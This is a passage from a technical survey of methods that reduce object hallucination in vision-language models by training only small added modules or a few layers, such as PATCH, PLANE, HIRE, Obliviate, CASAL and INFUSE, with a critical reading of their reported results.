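Without the list, the virtual tokens make the model slightly worse, and adding more tokens makes it worse still. Shang and colleagues kept the learning rate and the number of training passes fixed, so other settings might avoid the drop in performance with 100 tokens. But these results provide no evidence that virtual tokens alone can reduce hallucination.

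The tokens' starting values also matter. In the best version, the tokens start as the word vectors of an instruction to use the detection results and answer "yes" or "no". Tokens that start from random values do worse than using the list without any tokens. Shang and colleagues didn't test giving the model the same instruction as ordinary text, so some of the 1.3-point gain could come from its wording rather than from training.

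The results with positions only are the best evidence that the trained tokens are useful. Every object in this list is named "object" plus a number, so the model can't find the answer by looking for a name and has to work out what is in each box from the visual tokens. The untrained model does worse with such a list than with no list, but adding trained tokens raises its accuracy to 88.7%. The visual tokens must therefore contain information about these objects that the frozen model doesn't normally use.

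With the full list, the model mostly follows the detector. Shang and colleagues compared the detector's answers with those of MiniGPT-v2 after it received the list. Their four groups of questions total 3,063 instead of 3,000, probably because they wrote 2,670 instead of 2,607. The lower number would also match the reported accuracy. With that correction, the list reduced the model's errors from 308 to 97 on the questions the detector got right, but raised them from 191 to 240 on the 296 it got wrong. PATCH's accuracy on this model is 90.0%, close to the detector's 90.1%.

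A detector of this quality may not improve a current model much. According to *SAVAA* (2026), an unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answers 93.2% of POPE's random questions and 88.5% of its popular ones, averaged over three image collections.

### PATCH on other tests

Shang and colleagues also tested the POPE-trained tokens on PhD, a larger set of yes/no questions that covers attributes, counting, positions and sentiment as well as objects. Some of its questions come with a false statement, such as "There is definitely a bike in the image." MiniGPT-v2's accuracy was 47.9% without modification, 49.5% with the list and 52.8% with PATCH.

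These scores are very low for yes/no questions. The precision and recall imply that "yes" is the right answer to about 55% of them, so a program that always answered "yes" would score higher than PATCH. On new questions, the tokens improve on the list alone but don't make the model reliable.

When Shang and colleagues trained new tokens on 80% of PhD and tested them on the rest, PATCH performed well even against strongly misleading statements, while the list alone did not. The training questions included such statements, so the tokens may have learned to reduce their effect.

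On MME, the virtual tokens trained on POPE raised MiniGPT-v2's perception score from 1,317 to 1,352, while the list alone lowered it to 1,291. The cognition score fell from 270 to 261 in both cases. PATCH did worse than the unchanged model on counting, celebrities and artworks, and Shang and colleagues suspect that detector errors are one reason. Users concerned about these losses can restore the original model exactly by leaving out the list and the virtual tokens.

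### PLANE: experts in the image encoder

A module can also change the visual features before they reach the projector. In *PLANE*, Yin, Yu and colleagues (2026) start from the view that CLIP concentrates on the main objects in a picture and neglects details. They add three sets of LoRA matrices, which they call experts, to the encoder, one each for objects, attributes and relations.

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, too few for a detailed description. Yin and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT split long human-written captions into separate captions about objects, attributes and relations. Adding some captions from COCO gave 38,375 image-caption pairs. ChatGPT also wrote a false version of each caption, for example by changing a wooden spoon to a glass one or putting birds under a tree instead of on it. Each expert learned to match images with the true captions and reject the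 false ones.

When the model answers a question, the encoder processes the image four times, once without an expert and once with each of the three. A small network called a gate then compares the results with the question and mixes them:

f_k = g_k1 z_k1 + g_k2 z_k2 + g_k3 z_k3 + g_k4 z_k4.

Here z_k1 to z_k4 are the four feature vectors for square k of the image, and the weights g_k1 to g_k4 add up to 1. For a question about the dog's color, the gate could give more weight to the attribute expert, especially in the squares that show the dog. The mixed features then go through the original projector and language model. Yin and colleagues trained the gate on LRV-Instruction and kept the rest of the model, including the experts, frozen.

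PLANE has 332 million trained weights, almost as many as the 341 million that Yin and colleagues report for HA-DPO, which applies LoRA to the language model. LoRA at rank 32 on every matrix in CLIP's layers would add only about 14 million weights per expert, so most of the total is probably in the gate. The four passes through the encoder take little computation compared with the language model, and the measured time per answer stayed close to the original model's.

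Unlike the other trained methods in their comparison, PLANE needs only one round of gate training for several models. Yin and colleagues trained the gate with LLaVA-1.5-7B and then added it to five other models that use CLIP. On four MME tasks related to hallucination, the total score rose in all six:

| Model | Unchanged | With PLANE |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 555 | 582 |
| Mini-Gemini-7B | 561 | 586 |
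| Parrot-7B | 626 | 648 |
| Otter-7B | 446 | 465 |
| Vary Toy-1.8B | 434 | 471 |
| LLaVA-13B | 300 | 320 |

The scores vary considerably between runs. On LLaVA-1.5, the position score alone has a standard deviation of 20 points for the unchanged model and 13 with PLANE. The gain on any one model could be chance, but gains on all six models are unlikely to be. PLANE's lead over other methods is much less certain. VAF, which strengthens visual features without training, scored 581.7 on LLaVA-1.5, against PLANE's 582.3.

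The improvement in descriptions is modest. On AMBER, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 36.5% to 33.5%, whereas CHAIR-DPO more than halved it. Yin and colleagues don't report coverage on AMBER, but they measure it on GIFT, their own benchmark of 206 images with 2,120 annotated objects, attributes and relations. There, the share of hallucinated statements fell from 23.4% to 20.3%, while coverage rose from 53.0% to 54.1% and the descriptions stayed about the same length. A trained judge model labels the hallucinations on GIFT, and its labels matched human ones 84% of the time.

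One would expect a modest gain if CLIP's features already contain most of the information the language model needs. The gate's use of the question also seems to contribute little. In tests on Vary Toy, averaging the four sets of features provided 29 of the 38 points gained on MME, and the relation expert alone provided 34. Separate experts did help, since a single expert trained on all the captions gained only 12 points.

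The experts work only with the two versions of CLIP that Yin and colleagues trained them for. Newer models such as Qwen3-VL use different encoders, so they would need new experts and probably a new gate.

### Cross-attention layers

In LLaVA, every layer of the language model can use the visual tokens, but only through weights that stay frozen if the language model does. Cross-attention adds trainable weights for this purpose at several depths. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives the basic computation. For a text token with internal state h_i, the new layer computes

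c_i = Σ_j β_ij W_V v_j,

where the v_j are the visual tokens and W_V is a trainable matrix. The weight β_ij depends on how well W_Q h_i matches W_K v_j, with W_Q and W_K also trainable. The model then adds c_i to h_i and continues with the next layer.

This answers part of the objection that a projector acts only on the input. The state h_i reflects the question and the answer so far, so the layer can draw different information from the image at each word. After "with a cup and a", it could attend to the armrest beside the cup and lower the score of "remote" if nothing there supports the word. However, the layer can only add to the token's state. The frozen attention heads still use their original matrices to weight the earlier text, and the new layer has to counteract their output.

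DeepMind's Flamingo made this design well known in 2022. Flamingo keeps the image encoder frozen and feeds the visual features into new layers within the language model (*Not All Attention Is Equal*, 2026). It multiplies the output of each new layer by a trainable factor that starts at zero, so the language model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. Meta's Llama 3 vision models also freeze the language model, which preserves its text ability, and add a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer.

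The design saves some computation because the visual tokens don't pass through the language model's own layers. If a training example has 700 tokens, of which 576 are visual, the frozen language model processes only the other 124. The new layers, which can be large, still process the visual tokens.

*What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024) compares cross-attention with LLaVA's projector design, using each to connect the same image encoder to the language model Mistral-7B. With the encoder and language model frozen, cross-attention averaged 66.7 on the benchmarks, 7 points higher than the projector design. But it also had about 2 billion trainable weights, compared with 0.7 billion for the projector design, so some of the advantage may come from the extra trainable weights.

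*Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) reports that cross-attention did better than the projector design when the encoder and language model were frozen, but worse when both were also trained using LoRA, with about 200 million additional weights spread over the two. Cross-attention still had more weights in total, so adjusting the language model's own layers a little was apparently a more effective way to use the image than adding large new ones. *Efficient Architectures for High Resolution Vision-Language Models* (2025) also reports that cross-attention clearly beats a linear projector when the language model is frozen.

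These comparisons measure general performance, so they don't show whether cross-attention reduces hallucination. A direct test would compare CHAIR scores at equal coverage for the same frozen language model with cross-attention layers and with a projector of similar size.

### Correcting attention weights

Newer modules work on a finished vision-language model and intervene only when they detect a likely hallucination. *MHSA* (Ding, Xie and colleagues, 2026) corrects the attention weights from the answer to the visual tokens. A detector network first checks whether the weights resemble those of a hallucinated answer. If they do, a second network computes a correction, and the frozen model repeats its computation with the corrected attention weights.

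Ding and colleagues call this second network lightweight, but for LLaVA-1.5 it needs about 604 million trained parameters, almost 30 times as many as LLaVA's projector. Its size depends on the number of attention weights it corrects. LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 32 heads each and 576 visual tokens, which makes 589,824 attention weights for a single word. The network reduces these to 512 numbers and then expands them back to 589,824.

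On POPE questions about COCO images, the module raised F1 from 84.5 to 92.3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 85.6 to 93.0 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen's recall rose from 77.6% to 93.4% while its precision fell from 95.3% to 92.5%, so its gain came from missing fewer objects rather than inventing fewer. On adversarial questions about OpenImages images, the module made Qwen answer "yes" so often that accuracy fell from 68.9% to 65.3%.

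Ding and colleagues split the data by question instead of by image, so the module may have trained on other questions about the test images. This probably doesn't explain the gains on COCO, because a module trained on Objects365 images did slightly better there than one trained on COCO images.

For captions, Ding and colleagues trained a separate version that checks individual words. On Flickr30k images, the share of Qwen's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 37.5% to 21.0%, but coverage also fell, from 86.6% to 83.3%. On COCO, the share fell less, from 21.0% to 18.0%. The yes/no version increased the average time per answer by 43%, even though it corrected only 12% of the answers.

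### Editing internal states

*Hallucination-aware intermediate representation edit in large vision-language models* (Suo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HIRE, a method that changes the output of the attention modules instead of their weights. HIRE trains about 50 million weights, a little over twice as many as LLaVA's projector has.

To learn what a hallucination looks like internally, HIRE runs the same text through the frozen model with a clear image and with a very noisy one. An editor network learns to separate the part of each state that carries the meaning of the text from the part that changes when the image becomes unreadable. From this it computes a direction Δ that points toward the states produced with a clear image, and it changes a state h to

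h′ = h + αΔ.

Suo and colleagues set α to 1. A negative α makes the model hallucinate more, which they suggest could be useful in creative writing. A second network, the router, decides whether to apply the edit to each token, because words such as "on" rarely need it. The router reduced total computation by 27% compared with editing every token, with almost no effect on the results.

The editor learns from the states and the router learns from captions ranked by CHAIRi, so neither network needs an error signal from the language model. Training therefore avoids the backward pass that makes projector training resource-intensive, but it requires generating several captions for each image.

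| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | With HIRE | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | With HIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions with a hallucinated object | 51.3% | 30.2% | 46.2% | 35.6% |
| AMBER descriptions with a hallucinated object | 31.0% | 20.4% | 46.6% | 36.8% |
| AMBER coverage | 44.5% | 49.9% | 59.9% | 60.3% |

A module can therefore substantially reduce invented objects in long descriptions without changing any of the language model's weights. Shorter descriptions can't explain the drop, because coverage did not fall on either model. The rise in coverage for LLaVA-1.5 is less certain, because the original AMBER study measured 51.0% for the unchanged model, so the baseline of 44.5% may reflect different settings. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, coverage did fall, from 51.2% to 49.0%, while the hallucination rate fell from 30.9% to 22.0%.

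CHAIR-DPO's hallucination rate on AMBER, 14.7%, was lower than HIRE's, but its coverage, 46.6%, was also lower. HIRE hardly changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's other abilities. The model's MME score stayed at 1,752, and its score on SEED-Bench, another general test, fell from 64.3 to 63.8. Generating a COCO caption with HIRE took 15% more computation.

Suo and colleagues also tested the effect of editing different layers. Editing only layers 10 to 19 reduced the share of COCO captions containing hallucinations to 36.0%, compared with 42.0% for layers 0 to 9 and 46.8% for layers 20 to 29. A projector can affect these middle layers only through its visual tokens, which may explain why HIRE appears to do better on coverage than AdaVIB.

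### Smaller gains on newer models

*Self-Correction Inside the Model* (Fu, 2026) describes ICLA, a much smaller module that had a much smaller effect. Starting at layer 16, ICLA lets each token draw on its own states from earlier layers. All layers share the same new matrices, so it adds only 277,000 weights to LLaVA-1.5-7B and 105,000 to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training took about three hours on two RTX 4090 graphics cards.

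ICLA improved LLaVA-1.5's POPE accuracy by less than half a point in every setting. Measurements of the unchanged model differ by more than that. On adversarial A-OKVQA questions, Fu measured 69.4%, and Suo and colleagues measured 74.8%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ICLA's gains reached 1.4 points, and the score for detailed descriptions on LLaVA-Bench rose from 76.0% to 85.5%. GPT-4o graded these descriptions for overall quality, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer hallucinations.

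Fu also tested several older methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that most either made no difference or made the model worse. VCD, which compares the model's output with its output for a distorted image, lowered accuracy on random A-OKVQA questions from 87.6% to 80.8%. Fu saw no consistent pattern in Qwen's errors like the language priors that earlier studies had found in LLaVA. HIRE still works on the newer family, but it reduced the share of COCO captions containing hallucinations by only 23% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, compared with 41% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

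## Training a small part of the language model

Training a few of the language model's own weights and freezing the rest is a compromise between training only added modules and training the whole model. The trained part can be the output layer, one matrix in a single layer, a few dozen attention heads, or small LoRA matrices in the last layers. Unlike projector training, this can change the weights that produce the wrong word and shorten the backward pass.

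### Obliviate: unlearning phrases in the output layer

Li and colleagues' probing experiments led them to blame the output layer, so they developed Obliviate, which retrains only that layer. In a 7B model, the layer contains about 2% of the weights. Obliviate makes the model less likely to repeat phrases it has already hallucinated.

To collect these phrases, Li and colleagues had each model caption images from LLaVA's instruction data and compared the objects it named with those in the reference captions. They then extracted each hallucinated object with the words leading up to it, starting after the previous comma, period or correctly named object to keep accurate content out of the phrase. If a caption repeated a hallucinated object, they counted only the first mention. For example, if only the remote is hallucinated in "A man reads a book on a couch beside his dog, with a cup and a remote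 within reach," the extracted phrase is "and a remote". The phrase includes the connecting words because they help cause the error, since the model has to name something after "and a".

The loss has two terms:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | image, instruction, earlier words) + α Σ log p(δ | image, instruction, text before δ).

The first is the ordinary instruction-tuning loss on reference captions and other instruction data, which protects normal generation. In the second, δ is a hallucinated phrase, so minimizing the loss lowers that phrase's probability. The constant α sets the strength of the unlearning.

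The second term has no lower limit. Each tenfold cut in a phrase's probability, whether from 40% to 4% or from 4% to 0.4%, lowers the logarithm by 2.3. DPO's push weakens once the model has learned a preference, but this term keeps pushing the probability down, and only the first term counteracts it.

With all the other layers frozen, the effect of a training step is easy to calculate. Let h be the model's final state just before it writes "remote". The unlearning term changes the output layer's row for that word by

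ΔW_remote = −ηα(1 − p_remote)h,

where η is the learning rate. In another context with state h′, the score of "remote" changes by −ηα(1 − p_remote)(h · h′). It falls wherever the state resembles h, which may include photographs that really show a remote. This fits the results on POPEv2, where LLaVA-1.5-7B became much better at denying masked objects but recognized fewer visible ones.

Li and colleagues tested seven models on Object HalBench, which measures hallucination in long descriptions:

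| Model | Responses with a hallucination | Hallucinated share of objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.7% → 34.7% | 25.1% → 18.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44.7% → 33.0% | 22.8% → 16.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 17.7% → 16.3% | 11.5% → 10.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 19.7% → 19.0% | 13.2% → 11.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 18.0% → 16.3% | 10.2% → 10.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 15.7% → 15.3% | 9.8% → 9.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 15.4% → 15.2% | 9.7% → 8.2% |

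Only the two LLaVA-1.5 models improved clearly. Most of the response rates are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests a test with 300 responses. If so, the change for Qwen2-VL-7B is a single response.

The LLaVA-1.5 models were also trained on more data (12,000 hallucinated captions, compared with 2,000 for the others), but this explains only part of the difference. When Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 2,000 captions, its hallucination rate still fell to 38.0%, a relative drop of 19%, compared with less than 3% for Qwen2-VL-7B. The newer models may make fewer of the errors that the output layer can correct.

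Li and colleagues don't report coverage, meaning how many of the objects in an image a description mentions. Since the unlearned phrases include words such as "and a", training could make the model stop listing objects sooner. Other scores give no sign that the answers became less informative. GPT-4's rating of LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMHal-Bench stayed at 2.2, and the score for open questions on LLaVA-Bench rose from 61.5 to 63.5, but neither test measures coverage.

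The reported gain on POPE's adversarial questions is doubtful. Li and colleagues give an F1 of 77.6 for the unchanged LLaVA-1.5-7B and 84.5 after training, but the unchanged model usually scores 84.2. Their baseline also matches the 13B model's POPEv2 score to two decimals, so it may be a copying error.

Scores also improved on questions that had little to do with objects. On MME's yes/no questions, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score rose from 115 to 153 for color and from 92.5 to 152.5 for reading text. Training did not change the states that reach the output layer for a given question, so it must have corrected some of the model's errors by changing how that layer turns a state into "yes" or "no".

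### CASAL: one matrix in one layer

CASAL, by Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), trains a single matrix in the feed-forward module of one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this matrix has about 59 million weights, fewer than half as many as LLaVA's output layer. The method addresses hallucinations in which a model answers a question that it should decline because it doesn't know the answer, whereas CHAIR measures a different kind.

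CASAL builds on activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal states while it is answering. Training makes the model produce the same shift by itself, in three steps:

1. The model answers each question ten times. If at least seven answers are right, the question counts as known. If at least seven are wrong, it counts as unknown. Training leaves out the questions in between.
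2. At a chosen layer, the method records the state a(x) of the question's last token. It averages these states over the unknown questions and over the known ones, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a vector v. The target for an unknown question is a(x) + αv, which moves the state toward declining. The target for a known question is a(x) − αv.
3. Training adjusts the matrix so that the layer's output â(x) comes close to the targets, using the loss

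L = E_unknown ‖a(x) + αv − â(x)‖² + E_known ‖a(x) − αv − â(x)‖².

The trained matrix then replaces the original one. The two targets are opposite shifts, so the layer can reduce the loss only if its input distinguishes questions the model can answer from those it can't. If both groups are weighted equally and a question has probability p of being unknown given the input, the best shift is (2p − 1)αv. This is 0.8αv for p = 0.9 and zero for p = 0.5, where the input gives no information about which group the question belongs to.

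Each CASAL training step needs only the stored input to one layer, because the loss doesn't depend on the model's written answer. Yang, Qiu and colleagues calculate that CASAL takes about 30 times fewer operations per token than LoRA. Their figure for LoRA omits the operations needed to pass gradients back through the frozen layers, and including them would raise the ratio to about 67. However, the calculation also omits the forward pass that collects the states for CASAL. For layer 16 of 32, this pass takes about N operations per token for a model with N weights, while three training passes with LoRA take about 12N. Including it brings the ratio closer to 12 for the same number of examples. Both methods also need the ten sampled answers to label the questions.

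For text, Yang, Qiu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B. With 640 examples, CASAL matched or surpassed LoRA-based methods trained on 12,800. On held-out questions from PopQA, a test about people, places and works, the model originally tried to answer 74.4% of the questions outside its knowledge. This fell to 23.4% with CASAL, compared with 24.0% for instruction tuning and 24.9% for DPO. On questions within its knowledge, the model's refusal rate hardly changed, from 18.2% to 19.1%, but its accuracy fell from 91.1% to 84.3%.

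The vision-language experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and questions about photographs of dishes and landmarks:

| Training | Dishes: unknown, answered anyway | Dishes: known, refused | Landmarks: unknown, answered anyway | Landmarks: known, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 13.9% | 75.8% | 3.6% |
| Instruction tuning | 35.1% | 24.3% | 39.1% | 2.6% |
| DPO | 36.4% | 24.0% | 36.0% | 6.1% |
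| CASAL | 33.3% | 25.4% | 31.3% | 3.1% |

CASAL's lead over the other methods is within the reported margins of error (8.3 points for its result on unknown landmarks), so training one matrix worked about as well as the more compute-intensive training. With dishes, all three methods made the model refuse many more questions that it could answer.

Some of these refusals are probably not real. After CASAL, the model correctly answered 90.4% of the known questions about dishes and refused 25.4% of them, which adds up to more than 100%. The program that counts refusals searches for phrases such as "difficult to identify" anywhere in the text, so a hedged but correct answer can count as both correct and a refusal.

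None of these experiments tests whether captions name absent objects. A model that declines to name an unfamiliar dish could still mention a remote on the couch when there isn't one. Applying CASAL to captions would require labels for individual words instead of whole questions, since most captions mention both real and hallucinated objects.

### Retraining the heads linked to hallucination

After identifying attention heads associated with hallucination, Yang, Li and colleagues developed a method for retraining them. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it trains the output layer and the 30 heads most strongly linked to hallucinated words, about 3% of all heads. For MiniGPT-4, it trains 20 heads.

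The loss for each word of the answer is

L = −log p(y_t | image, instruction, earlier words) + λ Σ_h log A_h,

where A_h is the total attention weight that head h gives to the instruction and the text so far, and λ is 2. A head's attention weights always add up to 1. If it gives less to the text, it has to give more to the image or to the fixed system prompt. Halving A_h from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the penalty by 2 log 2, or about 1.4, and halving it again lowers it by the same amount. Like Obliviate's unlearning term, this penalty has no lower limit, so the ordinary loss on correct words has to keep the heads from ignoring the text completely.

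Training took 200 steps and used less than 3% as much computation as LLaVA's instruction tuning. The heads are mostly in the middle and later layers, so the backward pass can skip many of the early layers.

| Captions with a hallucinated object | LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | LLaVA-1.5-7B, NoCaps | MiniGPT-4, COCO | MiniGPT-4, NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 51.8% | 43.2% | 40.6% | 57.4% |
| Text weights set to zero when too high, no training | 29.6% | 35.6% | 35.2% | 46.8% |
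| Heads and output layer trained | 35.0% | 35.4% | 32.0% | 45.2% |

Yang, Li and colleagues identified the heads using COCO images, but the improvement on NoCaps suggests that they play a similar role for less familiar objects.

On LLaVA's COCO captions, the training-free version did better, but training has the advantage of not changing how the model runs. The training-free version has to compute attention weights explicitly, which rules out some fast attention software. Human raters also scored the trained model's text 4.01 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.99 for the unchanged model and 3.85 for the training-free version. The trained model's text became more similar to reference captions too, so its lower hallucination rate probably doesn't come from badly damaged text. Coverage still has to be measured separately, because neither the quality scores nor the similarity to reference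 captions can replace it.

Larger models may benefit less, though Yang, Li and colleagues didn't retrain heads in them. They counted the heads whose link to hallucination was at least a quarter as strong as that of the model's top head, and found 42 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 37 in the 13B version and only 10 in the 34B version of LLaVA-1.6. One unusually strong top head could make this count small. But the method without training also had a weaker effect on the 34B model, where it reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 23.2% to 20.4%.

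### Implicit Feature Stabilization: the projector and the last four layers

INFUSE (Implicit Feature Stabilization and Alignment), which Sarker and colleagues published in August 2026, trains the projector and rank-16 LoRA matrices in the language model's last four layers, and freezes everything else. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA on every matrix in those layers would add about 5 million trainable weights to the projector's 21 million.

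Sarker and colleagues note that hallucinations become more common when noise or masking changes a model's visual tokens. They therefore train the model to represent an image in nearly the same way when parts of it are missing. The training data are 2,000 images from RLHF-V with their original and corrected answers.

**Stage 1** treats images and text separately. For each image, the method makes 100 copies with random squares masked, passes them through the encoder and projector, and averages the results into an anchor z̄. Let z be the projected original image, z_old the same image projected with the weights from one training step earlier, and s the cosine similarity. The image loss is

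L = log(1 + exp([s(z, z_old) − s(z, z̄)] / τ)), with τ = 0.07.

One step changes the projector very little, so s(z, z_old) is close to 1. Raising the similarity to the anchor from 0.8 to 0.95 then lowers the loss from 2.9 to 1.1. The term with z_old is meant to keep the projector changing, but it contributes almost no gradient because cosine similarity is nearly flat near its maximum.

A similar loss for text trains the LoRA matrices. It moves the final state of the model's own answer toward that of the corrected answer and away from the final states of the hallucinated answers.

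**Stage 2** connects the two. A contrastive loss pulls the language model's final state for each image toward its final state for the right answer and away from its final states for the other answers in the batch. This stage also uses the ordinary instruction-tuning loss on the corrected answers.

The masking covers 97% of the squares, which leaves about 17 of LLaVA's 576 visible. A cup that takes up four squares would be at least partly visible in only about 11 of the 100 copies. An average over these copies can hardly represent the cup well, although Sarker and colleagues describe such changes as preserving the meaning of the image. They prove that the anchor gets closer to the average over all possible masks as the number of copies grows. This doesn't show that this average is a good target, and they say that the proof doesn't guarantee fewer hallucinations.

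For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the results on AMBER's descriptions were:

| Measure | Untuned | After stage 1 | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated share of objects (CHAIR) | 5.9% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Descriptions with a hallucinated object | 26.5% | 20.1% | 13.0% |
| Coverage | 62.3% | 62.7% | 67.4% |

Stage 1 reduced hallucination without lowering coverage, and stage 2 improved both. These gains are large for a current model, given how little Obliviate changed the descriptions of the older Qwen2-VL-7B. F1 on AMBER's relation questions also rose from 70.8 to 78.0.

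The gain in coverage may not hold on other images. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, coverage on AMBER rose from 61.0% to 68.1% after both stages, but on Object HalBench the share of real objects mentioned fell from 55.0% to 51.1%. Sarker and colleagues don't report the Object HalBench share for the untuned Qwen3-VL, so the evidence that its coverage improved comes only from AMBER.

It is also unclear how much the stabilization contributes, because Stage 2 includes plain instruction tuning on 2,000 human-corrected answers, which could reduce hallucination by itself. Sarker and colleagues don't report a run that trains the same weights on the same answers with only the instruction-tuning loss, which would be needed to measure the difference. They do compare INFUSE with DPO on the same data. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, 41.4% of AMBER descriptions contained a hallucinated object after DPO, compared with 24.3% after INFUSE,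 which also had higher coverage.

Training took 6.2 GPU-hours on H100 GPUs. It updates few weights but still needs a lot of computation, because stage 1 runs the image encoder a million times (five passes over 2,000 images with 100 masked copies each). For LLaVA-1.5, this takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations if the encoder also processes the masked squares, compared with about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ for full fine-tuning of the language model on 10,000 examples of 700 tokens. Using 10 copies instead of 100 would avoid most of this computation, but on LLaVA-1.6 it raised the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 24.3% to 29.5%.

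### Comparisons of different trained parts

An early systematic comparison dates from 2024, when Zhou, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for MultiModal Large Language Models*, tested four ways of adapting a frozen language model. Besides LoRA, they used:

- **Adapters**, which replace a state h by h + f(hW_down)W_up. The first small matrix shortens the vector, f is a nonlinear function, and the second matrix restores the original length.
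- **IA3**, which multiplies the keys and values in the attention modules and the intermediate results in the feed-forward modules by trained vectors. In a 7B model of LLaVA's design, this takes only about 0.6 million weights.
- **Prefix tuning**, which places virtual tokens before the input.

They tuned each model separately on seven datasets, once with the projector frozen and once with it trained. These are the average scores, with IconQA, a test on abstract diagrams, counted in two versions:

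| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, projector frozen → trained | Qwen-VL-Chat, projector frozen → trained |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 76.1 → 76.7 | 77.0 → 71.5 |
| Adapters | 74.6 → 76.3 | 77.3 → 75.3 |
| IA3 | 63.1 → 76.3 | 65.0 → 59.8 |
| Prefix tuning | 68.1 → 69.6 | 55.3 → 56.0 |

The most informative LLaVA result is for IA3, which changes the language model very little. With a trained projector, IA3 did as well as LoRA did with a frozen projector. Much of the improvement came from IconQA, where one score rose from 55.2 to 89.2. A trained projector can evidently help a nearly frozen language model learn an unfamiliar task, though these scores measure accuracy, not hallucination.

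With Qwen-VL-Chat, training the projector in addition to LoRA lowered the average score by 5.5 points. The losses were largest on one version of IconQA (91.5 to 71.9), VQAv2 (75.7 to 63.3) and OKVQA, a test that requires outside knowledge (53.8 to 43.5). Qwen-VL-Chat's projector is a cross-attention module, and Alibaba had already trained it on far more images than LLaVA's. Tuning it on a single dataset may have damaged what it had learned. A lower learning rate for the projector might have prevented this.

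Zhou and colleagues tested for hallucination using LLaVA-1.5-7B with the projector trained. They selected 100 images for which the original model's output contained no hallucination, then checked the tuned models' outputs after 3, 6, 9 and 12 passes over the training data. On average, 13 outputs contained a hallucination with adapters, 16 with IA3, 17 with LoRA and 25 with prefix tuning. As training went on, the number fell from 17 to 10 with adapters and rose from 15 to 20 with LoRA.

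Zhou and colleagues conclude that adapters have potential for reducing hallucination. But the original model had no errors on these images by design, so the test could detect only new hallucinations, not corrected ones. On MMHal-Bench, the tuned models hallucinated in 70–84% of answers, while Li and colleagues measured 59% for the unchanged model. All four methods apparently increased hallucination, with adapters increasing it the least. LoRA was also trained at four times the adapters' learning rate, which could explain why it made more errors.

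Newer comparisons use training that targets hallucination directly. Li and colleagues trained different parts of LLaVA-NeXT-7B and measured F1 on POPEv2. Training only the output layer raised the score from 81.9 to 83.4, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 80.4 and LoRA lowered it to 77.6. Yang, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, 51.8% of which contained a hallucinated object before retraining. Retraining the hallucination heads reduced this share to 35.0%, while training 30 random heads raised it to 54.4% and full fine-tuning raised it to 56.3%.

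These results don't show that training more of the language model generally increases hallucination. Li and colleagues suggest that unlearning across all layers disrupted the model's normal generation, which implies that their LoRA and full fine-tuning runs also used Obliviate's loss. A loss with no lower limit can do more harm when training can change every layer. A fair test of full fine-tuning would use a loss and settings suited to it.

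Other losses work well with LoRA throughout the language model. After training with CHAIR-DPO, 14.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO captions still had a hallucinated object, far fewer than after retraining the heads. For captions, the loss and training data seem to matter at least as much as which weights are trained.

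## What freezing preserves and what it gives up

If training leaves the language model's weights unchanged, and no added module acts on input without an image, the model's answers to text-only questions stay exactly the same, because the same text passes through the same weights. Retraining the language model can change those answers, and only testing can show whether its other abilities have suffered.

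LLaVA meets both conditions when training changes only the projector, because text-only questions never pass through the projector. LoRA matrices in the language model also meet them if the software switches the matrices off for text-only questions. Obliviate's retrained output layer does not meet them, but an operator could keep the original layer, which takes about 0.26 GB, and use it for text-only questions.

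Freezing preserves a language model only as it is when it is frozen. LLaVA-1.5's instruction tuning had already changed its language model, Vicuna, so freezing it during later projector training preserves the changed version, including any loss of text ability.

### One language model with or without images

Meta trained the image encoder and new cross-attention layers of the two vision models in *Llama 3.2* (2024) but deliberately left the language model's weights unchanged. Without an image, the cross-attention layers have no effect, so the model behaves like the Llama 3.1 text model. Meta therefore describes the vision models as drop-in replacements for the text models.

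Because freezing leaves the language model unchanged, one copy can answer both text-only questions and questions about images. The smaller vision model has 11 billion weights, including the language model's 8 billion, and takes up 22 GB at 2 bytes per weight. Running a retrained model of that size alongside the original language model would take 38 GB. With a frozen language model, developers also don't have to repeat their tests of text ability.

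Freezing also lets developers reuse the visual parts when the language model changes. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta first trained the visual parts on about 6 billion image-text pairs with the pretrained language model. It then replaced that language model with the instruction-tuned version and trained the visual parts further on conversations. The further training was probably necessary, since Iskandar and colleagues found that a projector works much worse when its language model is changed.

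A vision-language model can keep most of its visual ability when its language model is trained further. *Magistral* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on text alone, applied to Mistral models that already had image encoders. Scores on most visual tests did not fall, and accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, rose by 5 points to 70%.

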